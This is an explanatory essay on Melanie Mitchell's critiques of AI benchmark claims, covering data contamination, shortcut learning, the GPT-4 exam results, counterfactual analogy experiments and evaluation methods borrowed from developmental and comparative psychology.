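# Melanie Mitchell's Substack critiques of AI benchmark claims, emergence and human-level performance

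## What Mitchell says a benchmark score does and does not show

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist and professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research center in New Mexico. She received her doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1990 under Douglas Hofstadter, with whom she developed Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles, and she still works mainly on abstraction and analogy in people and machines. Her Substack newsletter, "AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans", shares its name with her 2019 book and has more than 61,000 free subscribers, according to the newsletter directory Sidestack. In it she examines claims about AI, for example that a program has passed the Turing test, that language models have learned to reason, or that a record score on a puzzle test amounts to abstract thought. She thinks companies, journalists and many researchers conclude more from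 test scores than the scores can support. In an interview with Benjamin Riley, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), she said she was not one of the "die-hard AI haters".

### Benchmarks and human baselines

Most of the systems in question are large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, has more than eight thousand elementary-school arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is usually its accuracy, the fraction it gets right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides any such evaluation into a task, a dataset and a metric. Evaluators often then infer from a model's performance that it has some ability, which the encyclopedia treats as a separate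 step.

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same items as the model. When a company or a newspaper announces that AI has passed "human level", it usually means that a model's accuracy on one benchmark is above that baseline. The comparison depends on who the people were and how they took the test, and it covers only those items. Most of Mitchell's argument concerns the further inference that the model reads or reasons better than people do.

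### The Nature headline

In the spring of 2024, the journal Nature ran a headline saying that AI now beat humans at basic tasks. The article drew on the 2024 AI Index, an annual Stanford University report, which found that AI systems had nearly matched or exceeded people in reading comprehension, image classification and competition-level mathematics. Mitchell responded in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), where she accepted the scores and called the progress amazing but rejected the headline. She repeated what she calls her mantra, that beating humans on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating humans at that ability. A test with "reading comprehension" in its name may measure only success on one collection of passages and questions, rather than reading comprehension in general.

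Mitchell uses the term "wishful mnemonic" for a benchmark name that describes what the dataset's makers hope it tests. Papers and headlines then repeat the name, and readers mistake that hope for a finding.

Raji, Bender and colleagues objected before Mitchell did. Their 2022 paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compared general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that claims to hold everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argued that a benchmark is always specific and finite, so none can stand for "language understanding" as a whole. Mitchell's claim is weaker, because on her account a benchmark could support a general conclusion if its scores predicted the general ability. She thinks few benchmarks meet that condition.

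### Why a score can mislead

In the 2024 post, Mitchell gives four reasons for doubt. She returned to the subject on December 4, 2025, in a keynote lecture at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Her write-up of the lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, was online by the end of March 2026. It adds two more reasons, the lack of any testing beyond accuracy and the habit of giving machines exams written for people.

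Data contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers, which can let the model score well from memory. Companies such as OpenAI do not release their training data, so outsiders can seldom check for contamination directly, but they can compare a model's performance on old and new items. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell describes such a comparison for OpenAI's GPT-4. The model did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. She considers this a strong sign that the earlier problems were in its training data. I agree, as long as the later problems were not also harder.

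Deleting the copied items would not be enough, because a model can piece an answer together from similar questions in its training data without having the general ability the test is supposed to measure. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval. It is harder to detect than copying, since nobody can search a training set for everything that resembles a question. Experimenters have to write problems that need the same reasoning but look unfamiliar, as Mitchell did with letter puzzles in invented alphabets.

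A system can also score well by using shortcuts, accidental regularities in the test items that lead to right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell's clearest example is a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. Photographs of malignant lesions more often had a ruler in them, and the network had learned to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. Another system did well at natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, because certain keywords happened to go with certain answers. These examples show that shortcuts occur and that accuracy scores don't reveal them, but they don't show that a current LLM depends on shortcuts for a particular benchmark. Mitchell thinks LLMs are probably better than any earlier system at finding such patterns in language, but this conjecture needs to be tested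 on each benchmark.

The first of the two additions concerns missing evidence. Most studies, she writes, report accuracy and stop there. They leave out four things:

- consistency, or whether the model gives the same answer when asked again;
- robustness, or whether its performance holds up under changes that would not affect a person's answer;
- generalization, or whether it does equally well on other tests of the same ability;
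- mechanism, or how it solves the items.

These checks can be simple. The Science News article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* described a study of 11 LLMs in which reordering the answer options of a multiple-choice benchmark could affect the models' performance.

The doubts described so far can be tested by comparing old and new problems, cropping out the ruler or shuffling the options, and seeing whether the score drops. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the general ability it is meant to measure. Experiments can only partly establish it, because someone must first decide what the ability is. Mitchell quotes a group of AI scholars who object to inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from success on Mathematical Olympiad problems. They argue that such reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and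 metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). A reader who defines mathematical reasoning more narrowly will not accept the objection, and more test scores will not resolve that disagreement.

Once an ability such as analogical reasoning is defined, Mitchell considers a benchmark for it valid to the extent that its scores predict analogical reasoning elsewhere. She concludes that most benchmarks lack validity because they have a poor record of predicting real-world performance, though in the two posts she asserts that record more than she documents it. There is also some evidence that test results can predict a good deal if researchers analyze them differently. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) describes a method, published in Nature, that builds an "ability profile" for each model and uses it to forecast results on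 unfamiliar tasks. According to the study, claims about AI reasoning contradict each other because the tests behind them demand very different levels of the same abilities. This supports Mitchell's distrust of using a single score to represent a broad ability, but it also suggests that the remedy may lie partly in better use of existing benchmarks.

Her last reason is about tests made for people, such as IQ tests, college entrance exams and the professional exams that made headlines in 2023. These may be reasonably valid for humans, but they have built-in assumptions, for example that the candidate has not memorized a large part of the internet. A person who passes a medical licensing exam has probably learned other things that a doctor needs and the exam leaves out. Whether this is also true of a machine is an open question, because it may have reached the answers in a different way. *Position: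 Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) calls for replacing such exams with tests developed specifically for AI. Mitchell's argument is conceptual, but it has a measurable consequence. If she is right, an employer will learn less about a model from its exam score than about a person with the same score.

These are all reasons why a score may overstate an ability, but none shows that a given model lacks it. They put the burden of proof on whoever makes the general claim, and the rest of her keynote covers experiments that could meet that burden.

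### Methods from the study of babies and animals

The title of Mitchell's 2025 lecture, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, draws on the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's 2023 comparison of ChatGPT's arrival to a space alien suddenly talking to us in an eerily human way. Mitchell pointed out that psychologists already study minds that can't be assumed to work like an adult human's, those of infants and animals, and have spent more than a century learning how to avoid fooling themselves. In her NeurIPS abstract, she wrote that the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance "may be due in part" to the neglect of their methods in AI.

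Mitchell draws her six principles partly from other researchers' work, which she credits, and adds to it. The comparison with infants comes from the developmental psychologist Michael Frank's *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023). Anna Ivanova's *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023) lists dos and don'ts, and a later version has 14 methodological considerations, according to Georgia Tech. Mitchell also cites a paper by Rane and colleagues on principles from animal cognition, and *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* by Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz.

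Mitchell's first principle is that evaluators should be aware that they, like other people, project human feelings and abilities onto anything that behaves a little like a person. She asks only for awareness because they cannot get rid of this bias. To illustrate it, she showed her audience a smiling baby, a smiling monkey and a smiling robot. The baby was probably happy, but in monkeys that expression signals terror, and the robot was running a program. Fluent text has the same effect on people, including scientists, and can make it seem natural to give a chatbot an exam written for students.

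The second, which she calls perhaps the most important and finds largely ignored in AI, is to doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and to design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behavior. Her first example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognize playing cards, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Observers suspected the trainer of signaling to him, but Hans performed even when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans was watching for slight changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. The questioners made them unconsciously, and Pfungst could not suppress his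 own even when he tried.

Sending the trainer away was also a control. It ruled out fraud by the trainer, but every other questioner still supplied the cue. A control rules out only the explanation it was designed to test, and Mitchell's second case, from research on infants, shows how long it can take to think of the right control.

In 2007 a group of researchers reported that infants as young as six months prefer those who help others. The infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill and slide back. In one scene a triangle pushed it up to the top. In the other, a square pushed it down. When offered both shapes afterwards, nearly all the infants reached for the helper. The researchers also ran control experiments to test simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward motion, and the preference disappeared in those experiments.

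In 2012 a second group, led by Damian Scarf, noticed a difference the controls had missed. The circle bounced up and down after the helper got it to the top of the hill, but it didn't bounce in the scene with the hinderer. The infants might have just liked the bouncing. Scarf and colleagues ran three versions, with the bounce in the helping scene, the hindering scene or both. The infants tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, and they split evenly when both scenes had it. J. K. Hamlin, the first author of the original paper, replied in 2015 with new experiments, which indicated that small differences in Scarf's staging might have kept the infants from seeing that the circle was trying to get anywhere. In 2024 a third group published a replication of the original study across 37 laboratories, with many more infants, and found no significant difference between how often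 infants chose the helper and the hinderer.

Mitchell calls this a strong negative result for the original hypothesis, and as far as she knows, that is still where the question stands. The result is weaker support for the bounce explanation, because finding no preference casts doubt on the effect that both explanations were meant to account for. She tells the story to show how the research was done. Over 17 years, groups that disagreed kept designing experiments to challenge each other's interpretations of the same behavior, which she finds rare in AI evaluation.

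Two further principles concern evidence that accuracy does not provide. The first is to vary test items in ways that should make no difference, to check robustness and generalization. Voudouris and colleagues give an example from computer vision, where networks that match people at naming objects in photographs can fail on images altered too slightly for a person to notice. The second is to be curious about mechanism. Many young children can recite the numbers before they understand that the words stand for quantities, and a psychologist who only listened to them count would not discover this. Mitchell says she is baffled by how little curiosity many AI researchers show about how their systems get their answers. In her own work with colored-grid puzzles, she asks models to state the rule they used.

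### Errors in the other direction

Her fifth principle guards against the opposite mistake, which is to assume that anyone who fails a test lacks the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability they have. The classic case is object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they do not know it is still there. Many later researchers have argued that they do know, but a young infant may forget the toy before acting or be unable to coordinate the movements to uncover it. If so, Piaget's test also measured memory and motor control.

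Voudouris and colleagues describe a similar case in dogs. Researchers first concluded that dogs lack object permanence because the dogs lost track of a reward that an experimenter moved inside a container. Later work found that the container itself distracted them.

Language models can fail for reasons of this kind. Many do badly at adding very large numbers, partly because they receive a long number as a few multi-digit tokens, which may not line up with the columns of the sum. Their errors may therefore not mean that they cannot add. Voudouris and colleagues report that dividing the digits into tokens from right to left can greatly improve the results. Mitchell gives the example of a 2024 study of fairly small models by Hu and Frank. The probabilities that the models assigned to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical from ungrammatical ones, but they did poorly when asked to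 make that judgment explicitly.

Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, takes this further than Mitchell does. He identifies two biases against machines. One is overlooking side demands like these. The other, which he calls mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a strategy as not real competence because humans do not use it. Criticism of shortcuts is vulnerable to the second charge, because a strategy can be unintended and unhumanlike without being wrong. The ruler in the skin photographs was a bad cue because it would fail on photographs taken differently. If a strange strategy kept working however the items changed, it would be hard to say what the system lacked. The robustness tests Mitchell calls for could distinguish such a strategy from a bad cue without requiring the machine to think as people do.

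The sixth principle is to study failures and value negative results. If a model scores 88 percent, she suggests examining the 12 percent it got wrong. Her example is the paper "Embers of autoregression", which traced some of GPT-4's puzzling errors to autoregression, the LLM training task of predicting each token from those before it. On two equivalent tasks, GPT-4 was more likely to err on the one whose correct answer consisted of tokens less likely to appear in its training data. A system that simply followed the task's rule would not be affected by how rare the answer was. An accuracy figure for either task alone would not have revealed this pattern.

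Mitchell has published negative results herself. As a graduate student, she and a colleague set out to confirm their adviser's well-known hypothesis about genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by imitating evolution. Their experiment did not support it, and they published a series of papers on why. She says that people in AI now call researchers who publish such results "deniers" and tell them that the systems are improving too fast for the results to matter, and that conference reviewers mark down replications as "incremental".

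There is not much in the six principles that is new, nor does Mitchell pretend otherwise. A list of five that appears in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) already has adversarial controls, robustness to changed stimuli, the analysis of failures and the separation of mechanism from behavior. Her own list has also been stable. Mitchell published an article on it in AI Magazine in 2026, again with six principles from developmental and comparative psychology, and she presented six once more, along with the horse, in an August 2026 podcast, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*

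### Better methods or harder tests

When models reach the top of a benchmark, AI researchers usually write a harder one. Nature's 2024 article had called for new benchmarks, and Mitchell agreed, but added that the greater need was for better scientific methods. She ends the keynote post by again favoring "more rigorous evaluation methods" over harder benchmarks. A harder test separates strong models from weak ones again, and its new problems are free of contamination for a while, but her other doubts still apply, because the test can contain shortcuts and its name can overstate what it measures.

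Mitchell passes over one advantage of harder tests. If a problem is so hard that nobody has solved it, a model cannot have memorized the answer, and a correct solution is an achievement however the model reached it. That solution still doesn't show what else the model can do, which is the question Mitchell's methods address.

Part of the industry has also moved toward psychology. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind write that there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence, and that this fuels subjective claims. They propose a framework that draws on research in psychology and neuroscience to describe what AI systems can do in relation to human cognitive abilities.

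## Exam results, spot checks and performance in real work

In the first weeks of 2023, several professors gave their exams to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. The best-known trial was at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. In *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, Terwiesch (2023) reported giving ChatGPT five questions from the final exam of his operations management course, and judged that it would have earned a B or B−.

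### The Wharton exam

The first question was which of seven processing steps limits the output of an iron ore plant. Two of the steps are reactors, and a student has to calculate each one's capacity by dividing the amount of iron it holds by the time the iron spends in it. ChatGPT correctly found that the second reactor, which holds 200 tons for four hours, can process only 50 tons an hour, less than any other step. Terwiesch gave this answer an A+, and gave another A+ to ChatGPT's calculation of how much inventory an antiques business would need.

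ChatGPT's other answers were weaker. Asked for the bottleneck in a cranberry plant, it correctly named the dryer, which handles 600 barrels an hour. But it put the capacity of the unloading station at 300 barrels an hour, when the true figure is about 2,800. Had 300 been right, the unloading station would have been the bottleneck, so the conclusion contradicted the working. Terwiesch thought the answer deserved a C at best, and a B− after he gave a hint. The last question asked how long voters would wait for a voting machine if ten of them arrive at random times each hour and each takes five minutes on average. The machine is busy five-sixths of the time, so the standard formula gives a wait of

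5 × (5/6) ÷ (1 − 5/6) = 25 minutes.

ChatGPT answered 50 minutes, because it confused the waiting time with the number of minutes per hour that the machine is in use.

These grades do not fit a simple story of memorization. Terwiesch adapted the cranberry question from a 1974 Harvard case that, he writes, business schools use more than any other to teach this type of problem. ChatGPT had probably seen plenty of text about it, yet did worse on it than on the iron ore plant. (Worked solutions to the case may be harder to find than discussions of it.)

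Terwiesch also graded the answers himself, knowing that a machine had written them. In *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (2023), by contrast, Choi, Hickman and colleagues used blind grading, as part of the regular grading, for ChatGPT's answers to four real law exams at the University of Minnesota. ChatGPT averaged a C+. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) criticized other early studies for leaving out unsuitable questions, such as those with images, and for often not grading blind.

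### Mitchell's reworded question

Mitchell responded to the news coverage in February 2023 with two posts titled "Did ChatGPT Really Pass Graduate-Level Exams?", in which she answered no. She took one of the two Wharton questions on which ChatGPT had earned an A+ and wrote a new one that tested the same concept in a different scenario. Mitchell (2023) called ChatGPT's response to it "incoherent" in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, a column for the journal Science.

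Mitchell explained her reasoning on The Jim Rutt Show that March (*Transcript of Currents 088*). Examiners assume that a person who does well on one set of questions would also do well on different questions about the same concepts. She asked how much ChatGPT understands of a concept if it can answer a question but not the same problem in another setting.

In the posts, Mitchell compared ChatGPT with Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that passed school science exams in 2019. On an eighth-grade exam, Aristo correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams. But it could only choose among the answers offered, whereas an eighth-grader with that score could usually also explain some of the science. The parallel is imperfect because ChatGPT, unlike Aristo, wrote out its reasoning and could improve an answer after a hint. An examiner would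 look for both abilities in an oral exam.

Mitchell's trial showed that an A+ on one question did not guarantee a good answer to another on the same concept. It could not show how often ChatGPT would fail, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question and one new scenario may happen to be harder than the original. Estimating the failure rate would require many rewordings, several attempts at each, and a group of students answering the same questions.

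### GPT-4's correct answers

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023 and emphasized its results on professional and academic exams. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed those results in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They cited Mitchell's reworded question as a possible sign of memorization and said a more elaborate experiment would be valuable. A reader commented that GPT-4 had answered Mitchell's prompt correctly every time in a few brief trials.

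The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 was better at this kind of problem. But Mitchell's post was already public, and another reader guessed that OpenAI had added the rewordings to GPT-4's training data. That seems less likely, because the main body of the data ended in September 2021, more than a year before Mitchell wrote her question. It remains possible because developers continue to train a model after this main stage, and OpenAI disclosed little about the data it used. Repeating the same prompt could not distinguish between the two explanations, so a new, unpublished scenario would have been a better test.

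Mitchell did try GPT-4 on a variant of a different problem, a test of physical reasoning that Microsoft researchers had presented as evidence that GPT-4 had attained a form of general intelligence. In her Science column, she reported that GPT-4 "failed badly" on her version. This was again a single case, but it shows that the new model could still fail in this way.

### Programming problems from before and after the cutoff

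The comparison of old and new programming contest problems gave better evidence of memorization. Horace He, whom Mitchell describes as an undergraduate researcher at Cornell, reported that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems published before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. Mitchell cited these figures in her post *Can Large Language Models Reason?*

In their own test, Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved those published before September 5 but none from after September 12. A contest's easy problems are unlikely to have become that much harder within a week, and GPT-4's training data ended that month. GPT-4 could also produce a link to the right contest from a problem's title alone, without internet access.

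This demonstrates memorization in one area of programming, but not that memorization inflated the results OpenAI published. AI Snake Oil pointed out that OpenAI had used recent contest problems for its own report, and that GPT-4 had done very poorly on them. The bar exam also seems to have been new. Outsiders could not repeat the check on most of the other exams because they could not sort the questions by date.

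### Mitchell's column on GPT-4's exam scores

Writing in Science in July 2023, Mitchell discussed GPT-4's high scores on the Uniform Bar Exam, the Graduate Record Exam and several Advanced Placement tests for high-school students. She wrote that such results would be extraordinary in a person, but that contamination, poor robustness and flawed benchmarks were reasons not to infer human-level intelligence from the scores.

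Mitchell objected to how OpenAI checked for contamination. OpenAI had taken three random 50-character strings from each exam question and searched the training data for exact matches. This method would miss a question that appeared in the data with different names and numbers. She asked for more openness about training data, which she thought would depend on open-source models.

GPT-4's most famous exam result was its score on a simulated bar exam, which OpenAI reported as a pass around the top 10 percent of test takers. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*, an MIT researcher later found that the comparison group may have consisted of people who had already failed at least once. Such a comparison would inflate GPT-4's ranking even if the model had worked out every answer itself.

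### Do scores predict performance at work?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. GPT-4's results on the exam offer some support for this. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, a researcher named Martinez noted that GPT-4 had particular trouble with the essays, which he considered closer than the rest of the exam to lawyers' daily work.

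By 2026 Mitchell was arguing more broadly, in The Yale Review, that benchmark performance "rarely predicts" what an AI system can do in the real world. One reason is that benchmarks cover what is easy to test. Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, observed that few people use language models to solve math problems or answer complex scientific questions, though several standard benchmarks test these tasks. He also cited a review of AI in law which found that the abilities with the greatest potential impact were the hardest to measure.

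Direct measurements of work are scarcer than benchmark scores. In early 2025 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to save time, but took 19 percent longer when they could use them. The models behind those tools did well on coding benchmarks, so the result fits Mitchell's claim. But the trial measured how fast experts worked with AI on code they already knew well, not what the models could do alone, and those models are now nearly two years old.

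In a more favorable result from 2025, OpenAI reported that leading models were approaching the quality of industry experts' work on a set of economically valuable tasks. Mitchell objects that this, too, is a benchmark and not an extended assessment in a real workplace. Her objection is fair, but producing a piece of professional work is much closer to doing a job than taking a multiple-choice exam is.

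Mitchell also argues that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks, because people have to see how their tasks relate and adapt when circumstances change. She gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, Mitchell writes, AI has not replaced any radiologists and there is a shortage of them. This counts against Hinton's forecast, but it's weak evidence about benchmark scores, because a hospital may keep its radiologists due to regulation, liability or rising demand even if a program reads scans as accurately as its scores suggest.

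The evidence supports a narrower claim than Mitchell's "rarely". High scores have been a poor guide to whether AI can take over a whole job and, at least once, to whether it would save experts time. Finding out how often scores fail to predict performance on particular tasks would require comparing many benchmarks with later results at work.

### Proofs of open problems

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood for 167 years, is one of the open problems that AI has now helped to solve. In August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI, had failed to prove it but had made significant progress on a related problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof.

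Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge had released 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had found all the steps valid. With Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, Alpöge had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

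Some of Mitchell's reasons for doubt do not apply to these results. Claude cannot have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Approximate retrieval is also a poor explanation for the whole achievement. Claude may well have combined known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too. It also could not have relied on a shortcut like the ruler in the skin photographs, because the checking programs accept a proof only if every step follows.

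Her other reasons still hold. One proof, however difficult, does not show how consistently Claude solves problems or what it can do outside mathematics. It is also unclear how much of the achievement was Claude's. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and did not believe that current AI could have done it alone. People also do not yet understand the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reported that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

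The Nature article that Mitchell criticized in 2024 had reported near-human results in competition-level mathematics, and two and a half years later AI was helping to settle the field's most famous problem. Rising scores in mathematics were a good sign of what was coming, although a proof is not a benchmark score and cannot directly confirm that scores predict anything. Mathematics may be unusually well suited to such predictions because a research problem, like a test item, is clearly stated and its solution can be checked, while most office work has neither property.

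### "Jagged Intelligence"

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review came out in June 2026, five months before the Riemann proof, but its argument does not depend on AI being weak at mathematics. She grants that AI systems have outperformed humans on advanced math problems, earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems. She asks how such systems can sometimes fail at elementary-school problems.

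The essay is named after a term for this unevenness. In *Phrase*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traced the term to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who used it in 2024. A 2023 paper had already described a "jagged technological frontier", where some tasks are easy for AI and others that seem similarly difficult are beyond it. Mitchell said in her newsletter post *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that the journal had chosen the title and that she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence".

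Her main example is a word problem from a study by Apple researchers. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. All the models in the study did substantially worse when the researchers added irrelevant details like this one.

The example no longer holds for newer models. A reader of the newsletter gave the problem to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 190 and noted that the small kiwis still count. By then the problem had been public for well over a year, so prior exposure could again explain the correct answer. But the reader also made up versions in which the five kiwis were blue, and then blue with large spikes, and Claude still counted them. When the reader asked separately what a small, blue, spiky fruit might be, Claude replied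 that it was not a kiwi. The reader concluded that Claude had recognized the counting problem as a math exercise and treated the description as irrelevant, much as a student would.

Several of Mitchell's other examples are also old. The comparison of programming problems involved GPT-4, and the skin-lesion study dates from 2018. They show how a score can mislead, but they are not evidence about the models of late 2026. She relies partly on Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as evidence that the problem persists. He said in the fall of 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Toner also argued, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that people should expect AI capabilities to remain extremely uneven. The general claim can therefore be true even though the kiwi problem no longer illustrates it. To test it on a current model, researchers would have to find new simple problems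 that the model fails and then check how common such failures are.

### Scores and rankings

Despite these weaknesses in scores, a field organized around benchmarks has advanced quickly. In 2012, for instance, a neural network's victory on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, set off the boom in deep learning that led to today's models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on the subject, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

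Part of Hardt's explanation is that rankings can be reliable when scores are not. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure, the models' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Developers choosing between two methods mainly need the ranking, but a claim of human-level performance depends on the score, which is less likely to hold up on new items.

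Even rankings are harder to trust for language models, because developers train them to different degrees on the kinds of tasks in popular benchmarks. One model may rank above another only because it had more of this training. Hardt and his colleagues have proposed giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

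## Experiments that change the test or ask how it was solved

Mitchell's reworded MBA question required the same reasoning as the original but changed the surface details, and it was a single trial. Other researchers have made the same kind of change to hundreds of items and checked whether the new versions were simply harder. Mitchell's group has also taken a more direct approach by asking models for their rule along with their answer.

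### Python that counts from one

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 counterfactual tasks, variants of familiar tasks that need the same reasoning under unfamiliar rules. One was based on the programming language Python, which numbers list items from zero, so item 1 of the list a, b, c is b. The researchers described a fictional language to GPT-4, ThonPy, that differs from Python only in counting from one, so item 1 is a. When GPT-4 had to work out step by step what short programs would produce, it was right 73.5 percent of the time for Python and 24.8 percent for ThonPy. When it had to write programs, it scored 82.5 percent for Python and 40.5 percent for ThonPy on the problems where the numbering matters.

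GPT-4 might simply have missed the instruction, so the researchers also gave it much easier questions, such as picking one item from a list. It answered 90.9 percent of these correctly in ThonPy, which suggests that it had mostly understood the new rule. At that rate, though, a program with five such lookups would be correct only about 62 percent of the time.

Addition showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2 percent of the time in ordinary base 10 but only 38.6 percent in base 9, which has no digit 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, as expected if it relied partly on having seen similar sums. But giving it 16 worked examples raised its base-9 accuracy to 88.4 percent, so the first score understated what it could do.

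Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and memorization lie on a continuum. GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the variants, and models that did better on the familiar tasks usually did better on the variants too. They therefore warn against discounting ordinary benchmarks, a caution that also applies to Mitchell's argument. They did not test people, but they suspect that people would also do worse on the variants under time pressure.

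### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Mitchell's best-known experiment of this kind included human participants. It responded to *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which reported that GPT-3 was more accurate than people on three sets of analogy problems and came close on a fourth. One set used letter strings, the kind of puzzle that Mitchell's Copycat program solved. In one example, abc changes to abd, and the solver must change pqrs in the same way. The usual answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

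Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models similar problems in invented alphabets. One scrambled alphabet used in this debate begins x y l k w b f z and later contains the run q a h v g. If qahv changes to qahg, the last letter has again moved one place, because g comes right after v in this alphabet. By the same rule, kwbf becomes kwbz, because z comes right after f. The reasoning is the same as in the ordinary alphabet, and only the order of the letters is different.

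Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people solved the variants about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Alphabets made of symbols such as % and & had the same effect. Changes to two of the other problem sets, one using grids of digits and the other using short stories, also had this effect in most cases.

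Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a scrambled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to count badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used the code to look up positions and solved 70 of 120 problems (67 percent of those with one-place steps and 50 percent of those with two-place steps). Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of nearly 200 people, while GPT-4 without code did worse than the people. A new alphabet gave almost the same results, so the model had probably not memorized the problems.

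Many of GPT-4's errors were also reasonable. In one problem, xklyw changes to xylkw. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters explains the change equally well. Alternative rules like this accounted for 46 percent of GPT-4's errors, compared with 39 percent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

The reply shows that a low score in a scrambled alphabet does not prove that a model cannot make analogies. Mitchell's own distinction between performance and competence allows for failures caused by a side demand such as counting. It is less clear that counting was the whole problem. Webb and colleagues told the plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code wrote out its reasoning at length, which could have helped by itself. Their best evidence for counting comes from ten problems that extended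 a sequence by a two-place step. GPT-4 got nine of them wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the step. The reply also does not address the story analogies, where nobody would expect counting to matter.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), including Mitchell, added children to the comparison in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*. They gave letter-string problems to children, adults and LLMs, first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet and in a list of symbols. The children and adults applied the same method to the unfamiliar alphabet and symbols, but the LLMs did not.

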